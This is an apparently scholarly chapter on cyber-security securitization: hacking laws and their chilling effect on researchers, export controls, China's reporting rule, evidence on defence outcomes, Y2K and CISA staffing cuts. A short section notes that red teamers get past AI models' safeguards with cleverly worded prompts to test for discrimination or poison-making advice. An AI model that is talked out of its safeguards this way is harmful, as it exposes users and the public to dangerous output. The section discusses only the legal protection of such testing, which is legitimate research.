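The Copenhagen School assumes that a securitizing actor must persuade an audience that could say no. Russians had little chance to oppose the blocking of Telegram. OVD-Info (2026), a human rights group, reports that the authorities rejected all 28 requests to hold protests against it on 29 March 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities gave reasons such as Covid rules and tree inspections. The police detained 27 of the few people who turned up.

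Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought that even authoritarian leaders had to argue their case to some extent. Juha Vuori, a Finnish scholar who studied China, proposed in 2008 that such leaders also make security claims for other purposes, such as justifying what they have already done or deterring opponents. The Moscow shutdown fits this well. The restrictions had already begun when the Kremlin's spokesman said they protected citizens, and he was not asking for permission.

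Other audiences have more power, especially the officials and companies that must carry out an order. Mediazona cites reports that Russian officials distrusted Max, the state-backed messaging app, so they bought separate phones for it, and that army units were told not to use it. In 2009 the Chinese government ordered manufacturers to supply filtering software called Green Dam with every new computer, officially to protect children from pornography. Users, companies and foreign governments objected, and American researchers found that the software let malicious websites take over a computer. The government postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect.

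The school's other condition, that leaders break rules which would otherwise bind them, is harder to apply where leaders can easily rewrite them. Under the wording adopted in February 2026, the FSB no longer has to cite a threat before shutting down a mobile network, so it may never make a security claim for anyone to accept or reject. The Paris School's approach works better here because it would start with the filters, the whitelist and the FSB's instructions to telephone companies.

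## Chilling effects: hacking laws, export controls and defensive research

Laws against hacking can also restrain people without officials having to persuade anyone of a new security threat. A researcher who fears prosecution may avoid investigating a flaw or keep quiet about it. Surveillance had a similar chilling effect on readers, but here people give up work that would make computers safer. Often they cannot tell whether that work is lawful.

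Evidence of a chilling effect would include abandoned research, cancelled events, and flaws that researchers found but did not report. In August 2008 a federal judge barred three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from presenting weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets at a hacking conference. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. In 2021 Germany's Christian Democratic Union filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann, a researcher who had told the party about a flaw in its campaign app. The party apologised and withdrew the complaint, but the Chaos Computer Club, a large German hackers' association, said it would stop reporting flaws to the party. These cases show that the effect exists but not how large it is, because abandoned work is rarely recorded.

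### Why defenders need attackers' tools

A company may pay a penetration tester to break into its network and show its weaknesses. The tester scans for open connections, guesses passwords and runs exploits against old software. A criminal would do the same, often with the same free programs. The tester can't easily leave out the exploits, because system owners often want proof that a flaw is real before they act. The main differences are that the tester has the owner's permission and uses the results differently.

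A law that bans a hacking tool affects both criminals and security testers. A law that bans unauthorized access spares testers who have permission but not volunteers who look for flaws uninvited, and a company that neglects security is unlikely to invite anyone. Legislators can make an exception for good motives, but criminals may then claim to have them.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which expanded a 1984 statute. A House committee report on the earlier statute cited *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war from his home computer, as a realistic picture of how home computers could dial into other systems. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, and victims can also sue.

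For years courts disagreed about whether someone with permission to use a computer violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by using it for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for money. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the Act, because he was allowed into the database. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) describes the test as "gates-up-or-down". A user either may enter a given part of a system or may not, and motive is irrelevant. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* quotes the majority as writing that if breaking any computer-use policy were a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals".

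*Van Buren* helps a researcher who only breaks a website's terms of use, for instance by opening an account under a false name, but not one who gets past a password to show that it is weak. The Court also left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a written rule can too.

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the Act.

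The department added that it had never been interested in prosecuting such research. If so, researchers had less to fear from federal prosecutors than they thought, but uncertainty alone can deter them. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that companies can still sue despite the policy, and that some state hacking laws are even broader than the federal one. In October 2021, for example, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website. The reporter had warned the state and held the story until it removed the data. Four months later, a county prosecutor declined to charge him.

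### Copyright and digital locks

Researchers who buy a device and test it at home avoid most problems with hacking law, but copyright covers the software inside it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might face legal action for presenting a paper on weak copy protection for music. He withdrew it from one conference, then presented it at another that August.

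Congress had included an exception for security testing, but it was too narrow to be of much use. The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions, which last three years. In 2015 the Librarian approved one for good-faith research on devices such as cars and some medical implants. Most of that exemption took effect a year later. The Librarian later widened it to other devices and renewed it in October 2024. Researchers may now break a lock to study the software behind it. But the exemption does not let them distribute a program that breaks the lock, because the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the Act's separate ban on such tools.

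### Germany's ban on hacking tools

Since August 2007, section 202c of Germany's criminal code has made it a crime to prepare a computer offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit it. Some German developers took their programs offline or moved them abroad. A computer magazine tested the law by filing a complaint against the government's information security agency, which had linked to a password-guessing program. Prosecutors declined to pursue the complaint. In 2009 the Constitutional Court held that the section covers a program only if its makers intended it for crime, not merely because criminals could use it.

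This ruling removed much of the legal risk for toolmakers, but not for people who enter a system without permission. In January 2024 a court fined a programmer 3,000 euros for using a password he had found in a company's software to open a database that exposed the data of some 700,000 shoppers. An appeal court upheld the fine that November. In the same month the justice ministry proposed exempting people who enter a system to find a flaw, intend to report it and do no more than necessary. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass the bill. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty.

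### Britain's long wait for a defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 bans unauthorised access to computers whatever the motive. Parliament later made it an offence to supply tools that the supplier believes are likely to be used for hacking. Since 2020, campaigners have asked for a statutory defence that would let researchers on trial argue that their work was legitimate. Successive governments resisted. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at such a defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", as Computer Weekly reported. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, included reform of the Act.

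The safeguards turned out to be strict. According to people briefed on the plans, whom The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites:

- The defence would cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not check whether it was real.
- They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4 per cent of the profession.
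- They would have to do the testing themselves and could not direct anyone else to do it.

The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. Germany is a poor example, given the fine, but since 2023 Belgium has protected people who look for flaws without permission if they report them promptly and do no more than necessary. The British plan would instead base protection largely on who the person is, which would exclude most students, hobbyists and foreign researchers, however careful they were.

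The Record also describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer advised the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may well be true, but a company can hardly use such an assurance to buy insurance or instruct its staff. The reform is now part of a National Security Bill, which the government expects to introduce next year, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026).

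### How a control on spyware reached ordinary research

Export controls raised similar problems, although the best-known case began as an attempt to protect dissidents. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had targeted Bahraini activists with FinFisher, commercial spyware that European companies sold to governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and are expected to require licences to export them. In December 2013 the group added items related to "intrusion software" to its lists.

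To meet the definition of intrusion software, software had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to take or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program ran instructions from outside. The negotiators controlled the systems for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

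But many exploits work by running outside instructions, including harmless ones that researchers write to prove a flaw exists. "Technology" in export law includes technical knowledge, so a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could need a licence, even though it is much the same information that a researcher sends to a manufacturer. Penetration-testing products create and deliver exploits, as does a spyware company's control system. The negotiators had described a technique that spyware shares with defensive tools, rather than its use against people without their consent.

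In May 2015, the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which confirmed that the controls would include penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally refuse one for products with zero-day capabilities. American export law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the United States as an export. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

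The department received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the rule was too broad, would burden legitimate work with licensing and could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, wrote that the rule would directly affect his research and that the department's attempts to clarify it had not solved the problem. EFF (2015) argued that the draft went much further than Britain's version of the same control, which did not restrict vulnerability reporting.

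Privacy International, a British group that had campaigned against the spyware trade, disagreed, arguing in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits or their development and sale. The list did leave out the exploits themselves. But the department had written that controlled technology included proprietary research on exploiting computers, so researchers had good reason to worry about the American draft.

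The department withdrew the draft in late July. In September HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that it had planned to sponsor, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the controls. The organiser ran a smaller contest without HP. Researchers at such contests demonstrate flaws that manufacturers can then fix, so HP's withdrawal was a limited loss for defence.

### The revision of 2017 and the American rule

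American officials went back to the Wassenaar group and won changes in December 2017. The group narrowed the control on hardware and software to "command and control" systems, which operators use to direct spyware on other people's devices. It also exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

The United States issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. As Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) explains, it created a licence exception, so most exports of controlled items need no individual licence. An exporter has to go through roughly these steps:

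1. Check whether the item is controlled at all. Published software and research are not, nor is technical information shared to report a flaw.
2. Check the destination. The exception does not apply to a few countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran and North Korea.
3. Check the customer. Government customers in a longer list of countries, including China and Russia, generally need a licence. So do many private customers in some of them, but not if they receive the item to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
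4. Consider the purpose. The exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

The last step addresses consent, which the 2013 definition had left out. This version received only 12 comments. One company warned that people would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before talking to them, which would discourage collaboration. The department replied in its final rule, Federal Register (2022), that such checks would sometimes be necessary but few people would need a licence. Another commenter said the department's estimate of compliance costs, $2,520 a year, was far too low, but nobody offered an alternative.

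So the worst of the chilling effect came from a draft that never became law. Governments corrected the wording because outsiders with technical knowledge could read it and object, which outsiders can rarely do with classified programmes. Even so, an American rule took effect only more than eight years after the original agreement.

### Did the controls curb spyware?

The Commerce Department said the 2021 rule would help ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices" (quoted in Wiley Rein's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*). But most of the notorious spyware companies were in Europe and Israel, and a licence requirement only works if the government is willing to refuse licences. Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015. That July someone published the company's internal files, which showed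 sales to governments such as Ethiopia's and Sudan's. Italy revoked the licence the following year.

Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but licenses spyware exports under its own law. It approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus, which governments later used against journalists and activists. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing targeted one company for how customers had used its product and did not restrict other people's research.

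The Wassenaar controls may have had more effect in Germany. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher's companies with selling spyware to Turkey without the required export licence. By then the companies were insolvent. The controls gave prosecutors a basis for charges but did not stop the trade, and defining them to cover defensive tools had not made them more effective.

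### China's two-day rule

Chinese law lets researchers look for flaws but restricts whom they may tell. Under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, companies that make network products must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. Researchers may not normally publish details before a fix is available, and they may not give undisclosed information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer.

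In late November 2021, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The foundation published a fix in December. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. The researcher had acted correctly by the usual standards of the profession, but other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should report flaws to the ministry at once.

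In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the vulnerability reports with bodies linked to state security. Chinese spies may therefore learn of a flaw before most users can fix it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody outside China can trace specific attacks to these reports.

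Other governments also want early notice. From September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting to be reported within 24 hours. The duty covers only these flaws, so it does not give the authorities a supply of unused ones.

### What researchers say about the law

In December 2016, a working group convened by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a survey of 414 security researchers. Sixty per cent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a manufacturer to disclose a flaw. But 92 per cent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure, so the threat did not usually stop most of them. Because the respondents chose to take part, they were probably more interested in disclosure than most researchers. The survey also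 came before *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington group that favours reform, published interviews with 20 researchers in 2018. The researchers named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the copyright law as major risks, and some had avoided or changed projects because of them. The interviews can show how legal worry affects a decision, but the sample is too small to show how common it is. In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign found in 2020 that 80 per cent of security professionals worried about prosecution for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. CyberUp was campaigning to change the law, and its figure doesn't measure how many people abandoned work because of that worry.

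Security research as a whole has continued. The main public catalogue of software flaws gained about 6,500 entries in 2016 and about 40,000 in 2024. Much of the growth reflects more software, more organisations that can add entries, and bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. A company with a bug bounty gives outsiders permission to look, so the totals are weak evidence about research on systems whose owners have not given permission. Comparing the number of uninvited reports before and after a legal change, such as Belgium's in 2023, would be more useful.

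### People who test AI systems

Researchers also test AI models by trying to make them misbehave, which is called red teaming. Often they need only an ordinary account and some cleverly worded prompts. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney argued in a 2024 paper that it is unclear whether someone who gets around a model's safeguards this way has passed a closed gate in the sense of *Van Buren*.

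The Justice Department's policy protects people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". It may not protect a tester who wants to know whether a model discriminates against black applicants or gives advice on making poisons. In 2024 researchers asked for a copyright exemption that would cover such work. The Librarian of Congress refused it that October on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office found that the main obstacles to the research came from companies' terms of service and control of accounts rather than from the ban on breaking digital locks.

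A company can close a tester's account without going to court. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues published a paper and an open letter, signed by hundreds of people, asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith research. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly meets this request, but only for companies that sign its safety chapter. They promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data.

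AI also complicates the British reform, because security researchers increasingly let AI agents search for flaws autonomously. The government's plan would require accredited people to carry out tests personally, and The Record reports that the plan does not address whether an AI agent's work would qualify. Yet Martin reports that in October 2026 the government set aside £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to search for vulnerabilities.

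## Protection: did cyber securitization make anyone safer?

Britain's new centre will look for vulnerabilities, but people will be safer only if it finds serious ones, manufacturers fix them, users install the fixes, and attackers cannot easily switch to something else. The warnings that began in the early 1990s raise the same problem on a larger scale. They could have led to more attention and money, new institutions, better defensive practice or less harm, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

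A government can raise its cyber budget but spend much of the money on offence, or set up an agency whose advice a small water company lacks the staff to follow. Companies can repair software faster because their insurers require it, with no agency involved. Harm can also grow while defences improve, because people do more of their banking and business online each year, which gives thieves more to steal.

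### Why incident counts mislead

The number of recorded cyber incidents rises when there are more attacks, but also when defenders look harder for them or a new law makes victims report them. A law that requires companies to disclose data breaches will make breaches seem more common at first, even if it has already begun to prevent some.

Google's figures on the zero-days that attackers use are hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Mobile phone systems accounted for 15, up from nine. Better defence explains part of that increase, because attackers sometimes needed three or more flaws to get into a well-protected phone, and each flaw was counted separately. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total, a record low. Charrier and colleagues take this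 as a sign that stronger browser security is working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

The count comes from Google, a vendor that makes a leading browser and the Android phone system and sells security services. It leaves out flaws that attackers used without anyone noticing. Still, 21 of the 90 flaws were in security and networking products, so buying security products does not by itself make a buyer secure.

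### What victims report to the FBI

Americans who lose money to online crime can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses rose from $17.8 million in 2001 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and annual complaints rose from about 50,000 to just over a million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

Few people knew about the centre in 2001, so some of this growth is growth in reporting. But increased reporting cannot easily explain the recent rise. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints increased by about 27 per cent, while losses increased fivefold. The average loss per complaint rose from roughly $5,300 to $20,699, far more than inflation explains. Unless people with large losses have become much more willing to complain than people with small ones, online crime is doing a lot more damage than it did five years ago.

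Most of this damage has little to do with the disasters that officials warned about. Fraud accounted for 85 per cent of reported losses in 2025. The largest share was investment fraud, in which criminals often befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake trading platforms. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to online crime of all kinds. The FBI classes five types of crime as "cyber threats": data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets and SIM swaps, in which a thief takes over someone's phone number. Together they accounted for about $518 million in reported losses, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

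That share is certainly too low. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses, a figure it says normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims give no figure. UnitedHealth alone put its 2024 costs from a single ransomware attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare at about $3 billion. The FBI's data are therefore good evidence that fraud has grown but poor evidence of the cost of break-ins.

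Better software would not have stopped most of the fraud either, because the victims sent the money themselves. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people caught in cryptocurrency scams and warns them. The bureau says the programme has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025 alone.

### Are defenders gaining?

*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025), from Columbia University, is the most ambitious attempt to answer this question. It sorts existing figures into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and sets out what one would expect to see in each category if defenders were gaining. For example, intruders would have to give up easy methods such as using stolen passwords, and companies would detect intruders sooner.

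Nearly all their data come from companies that sell security products or services. Measures of threat and vulnerability had mostly improved:

- Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found that the typical time between an intrusion and its discovery had fallen from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen.
- Veracode, which tests software, found that 52 per cent of the applications it scanned in 2025 had none of the best-known serious flaws in web software, up from 32 per cent in 2020.
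- Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, found that its customers' median time to fix a serious flaw had fallen from 112 days in 2017 to 37.

Most measures of the harm from cyber incidents had worsened. Cyentia, a research company, found that firms reported 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and that the median loss per incident was 15 times as high. But insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents had fallen, and ransomware gangs took in 35 per cent less in 2024, partly because more victims refused to pay.

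Healey and Jain say their project is "about public policy, not science". They argue that policymakers can be more confident in a trend when several companies find it in separate data. This is reasonable, but the datasets may share a bias. Organisations that pay for software scans or penetration tests probably take security more seriously than those that don't, so the data may mostly show careful organisations becoming more careful.

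Cyentia's figures support this suspicion. Companies with revenues above $1 billion were a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses were twice as likely. Defence may have improved for companies that can afford it, and attackers may have moved on to everyone else.

Healey and Jain also count declared states of emergency and high-level White House meetings about cyber incidents as signs of growing consequences. Nobody declared an emergency over a cyber incident before 2015. Most of the later declarations followed the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, when the company shut down its pipeline supplying fuel to the American east coast. Fuel shortages are a real harm, but after two decades of warnings a governor may also be quicker to declare an emergency, so these figures partly measure securitization itself.

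Mandiant's newer data are less encouraging. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to discover an intruder rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days for espionage. But victims discovered 52 per cent of intrusions themselves, up from 43 per cent. A three-day rise in one company's caseload is not enough to show that the long improvement has ended.

A change in the speed of attacks is harder to interpret. Healey and Jain welcomed a fall in the average time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, because it might mean that faster repairs were forcing attackers to hurry. Kutscher's estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, meaning that attackers began, on average, a week before a repair existed. By Healey and Jain's reasoning this would be further progress, but defenders can't install a repair before it exists. The average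 can fall because defenders are putting attackers under pressure or because attackers are getting better, so on its own it doesn't show which side is winning.

### Unfinished federal work

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is a useful check on the vendors because it sells nothing. According to GAO (2026), it has made about 4,000 cyber security recommendations to agencies since 2010, and they have acted on about 3,300. GAO (2024) had earlier found a larger share outstanding, with agencies yet to implement 567 of 1,610 recommendations in its public reports, or 35 per cent. The larger total presumably includes recommendations that GAO did not publish.

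Some of the unfinished work is basic. In November 2026, GAO's *Information Security* listed 40 open recommendations about "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside. One is for the Department of Agriculture to plan how it will identify everyone and everything using its network. Another is for the Department of Commerce to document who is responsible for zero trust work.

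GAO also examined how the government protects food and agriculture, which it counts as critical infrastructure. GAO recommended that the Department of Agriculture hold cyber emergency exercises and that the Food and Drug Administration write plans for coordinated action in a cyber disaster. Open recommendations vary widely in importance and do not show that an incident has occurred. But after thirty years of official warnings about such a disaster, the agencies responsible for the food supply had not finished preparing for one.

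### Three ordinary measures

Several less dramatic policies have measurable results. One requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. California passed the first such state law in 2002, after an intruder got into a state payroll database, and the law took effect in 2003. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint had to tell Californians that it had sold personal records to fraudsters. People elsewhere wanted the same warning, and most states soon passed similar laws.

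Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied these laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). States adopted the laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not have one yet. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

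This effect is modest, and an earlier version of the study with fewer years of data found no statistically significant effect. But the true effect may be larger. National companies often notified customers in every state once one state required it, so people in the comparison states benefited too. A warning letter may also prompt victims to complain, which would hide some of the improvement.

Repair deadlines are another such measure. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. Civilian federal agencies had to fix each one by a set date, usually within two weeks for recent flaws. Bitsight, a security ratings company, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others.

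That comparison exaggerates the effect of the list, because people would fix a flaw faster anyway if they knew attackers were using it. Bitsight's finding that federal agencies met the deadlines more often than other organisations is better evidence, since both groups faced the same flaws but only the agencies had to comply. It does not show how many break-ins the deadlines prevented.

In 2026 CISA replaced both the directive behind these deadlines and an older one that set deadlines by severity. GuidePoint Security's *BOD 26-04*, a vendor's blog post, welcomes the new emphasis on actual risk but warns that auditors could turn it back into a checklist. Agencies now have three days to fix certain especially dangerous flaws, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. A short deadline helps against the many attackers who copy a technique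 once it is public, but not against those who exploit a flaw before a patch exists.

Google's work on Android keeps a whole class of flaws out of new code. In older programming languages such as C and C++, a programmer can easily write code that reads or changes the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers have exploited such mistakes since the 1980s. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Google wrote more of Android's new code in these languages and kept finding and fixing flaws in the old code instead of rewriting all of it.

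By Google's own figures, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Google also reported a large fall in the number of memory errors, so the drop in their share was not just the result of other flaws becoming more common. Memory errors remain a serious problem elsewhere. Charrier and colleagues attribute about 35 per cent of the zero-days used in 2025 to them.

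None of these measures required anyone to predict a national disaster. California's legislators were responding to a theft, and Google had commercial reasons to avoid repeatedly fixing the same kinds of mistakes. The repair deadlines are the most closely linked to such predictions. They rest on a 2014 law about the routine administration of federal computer security, but CISA, which sets them, probably owes part of its existence to decades of warnings about critical infrastructure. Warnings of catastrophe may therefore have helped to create the agency without being necessary for one of its most useful policies.

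### The Y2K problem

Defenders of the warnings can argue that no cyber Pearl Harbor has happened because people took them seriously. The same argument arose over the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Burton and Lain (2020), in *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, describe the fear that followed. Time magazine asked on its cover whether the world would end, and Britain put its armed forces on standby to help with public services. Governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on preparations, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

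Burton and Lain call the Y2K bug a "damp squib" and present it as an early case of officials overestimating a technological risk. They cite the Australian economist John Quiggin, who called it a moral panic. But the New Year would also have been quiet if the repairs had worked. The excited headlines show that people were frightened, but they aren't evidence that the computers would have worked without repairs.

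Comparing those who prepared heavily with those who did not can help separate a false alarm from a successful repair. Quiggin made this comparison and noted that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less than the United States without suffering much worse failures, which counts against the most frightening forecasts. However, those countries depended less on computers at the time and used a lot of American software that its makers had already repaired.

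Engineers could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program. If the copy failed, the repair had prevented at least that failure. Accidents provided similar evidence. At the end of 1996, control computers at an aluminium smelter in New Zealand shut down because they could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the shutdown damaged the plant.

Engineers missed some errors. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after 1 January 2000, and 154 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Some women with affected pregnancies were told that their risk was low. Such errors could be very harmful, but they stayed local and did not set off other failures. The bug was real and many of the repairs were worth making, but there is little evidence that they saved society from collapse. A cheaper programme focused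 on essential systems would probably have prevented most of the harm.

It is harder to tell whether defences worked against cyberattacks than against Y2K, because the Y2K bug had a fixed date and nobody was controlling it. Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working* points out that a lack of damage from Russia's attacks on Ukraine could reflect either successful defence or a surprisingly half-hearted attack.

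The best evidence of successful defence would be a working weapon that defenders caught before it did any damage, such as the malware aimed at Ukrainian substations in 2022. Records of an attacker's plans would also help, though intelligence agencies rarely publish them. To test policies, governments could copy the method of the breach-notification study. For example, a regulator with staff to inspect only half the country's water companies each year could choose them at random, then compare how many in each half were hacked.

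Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. An earlier version of the Columbia project, published by Lawfare, listed "a longer mean time between catastrophes" among the signs of success. That is the right test of a warning about catastrophe, but if an attack on the scale of NotPetya happens once every ten or twenty years, it will take a very long time to measure the average.

### The cuts at CISA

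The warnings do not seem to have won lasting support for defence, even for CISA, the agency Congress created in 2018 to protect federal networks and help the companies that run critical infrastructure. Its staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability’* reports that the White House accused CISA of having been "a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex". The Trump administration did not argue that the cyber threat had shrunk. The dispute went back to 2020, when the agency worked against false claims about elections and its director contradicted President Trump's claims of fraud. Officials said they wanted CISA to return to its core mission.

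The cuts went well beyond work on misinformation. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding a centre through which states and towns had shared warnings about attacks for free, and the centre began charging for membership. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs*, CISA's budget request for 2027 proposed cutting 867 positions, including 120 of the 145 in the division that works with companies and other outside partners. A large bank could manage without that help far more easily than a small town.

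Utility Dive, an energy industry publication, reported that members of both parties objected to the turmoil. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary said CISA probably needed about 600 more people. IBTimes UK reports that by the autumn the agency was exempting itself from hiring limits, and that the White House said the agency had added more than 200 staff and expected more than 400 others. Rebuilding is slow because new employees need security clearances and many of those who left had years of experience.

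Cyber threats remained a matter of national security throughout these cuts, and Congress even provided new money for offensive operations. But that status did not protect the civilian agency from a partisan dispute, although the Copenhagen School would expect a fully securitized issue to be partly shielded from ordinary politics. Officials can agree that a threat is grave and still dismiss the people who deal with it, because they may disagree about who should be in charge or what those people should do.

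The return to hiring may be a delayed effect of the security framing, since critics of the cuts constantly cited attacks on infrastructure. But the change also followed a war with Iran and months of complaints about vacant posts, so it is hard to say how much the older warnings contributed.

Nobody has measured what the cuts did to security. House Democrats asked GAO to investigate in August 2026, acknowledging in their letter that "little is known" about the effects. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but that is weak evidence against the cuts, because most of the losses came from fraud that CISA was never meant to stop.

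### A verdict on each outcome

The warnings were most effective at attracting attention and money. Cyber security went from a specialist concern in 1991 to a permanent part of national budgets and legislation, and talk of catastrophe very likely contributed. Actual espionage and data theft also prompted new commands and laws.

The record on institutions is mixed. Governments created new agencies, and some of them do useful defensive work. But in the United States, the military and intelligence side proved more durable than the civilian side, which lost more than a quarter of its staff in a single year.

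Defensive practice has improved. The evidence of improvement is fairly good for large companies and for products such as browsers and phones, but much weaker for small organisations. The warnings deserve only modest credit, because commercial pressure and ordinary regulation explain the best-documented improvements at least as well.

The warnings did worst at reducing harm. Fraud losses have grown enormously, and the available data suggest that break-ins have become more frequent and more expensive. There has been no national catastrophe, but there is no good evidence that the warnings prevented one. Losses may have been higher without the warnings, but no existing study can show by how much.

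## How AI risk has been framed as a security threat

In the 2020s similar warnings were made about AI, and this time some came from the companies that make the technology. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That November the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

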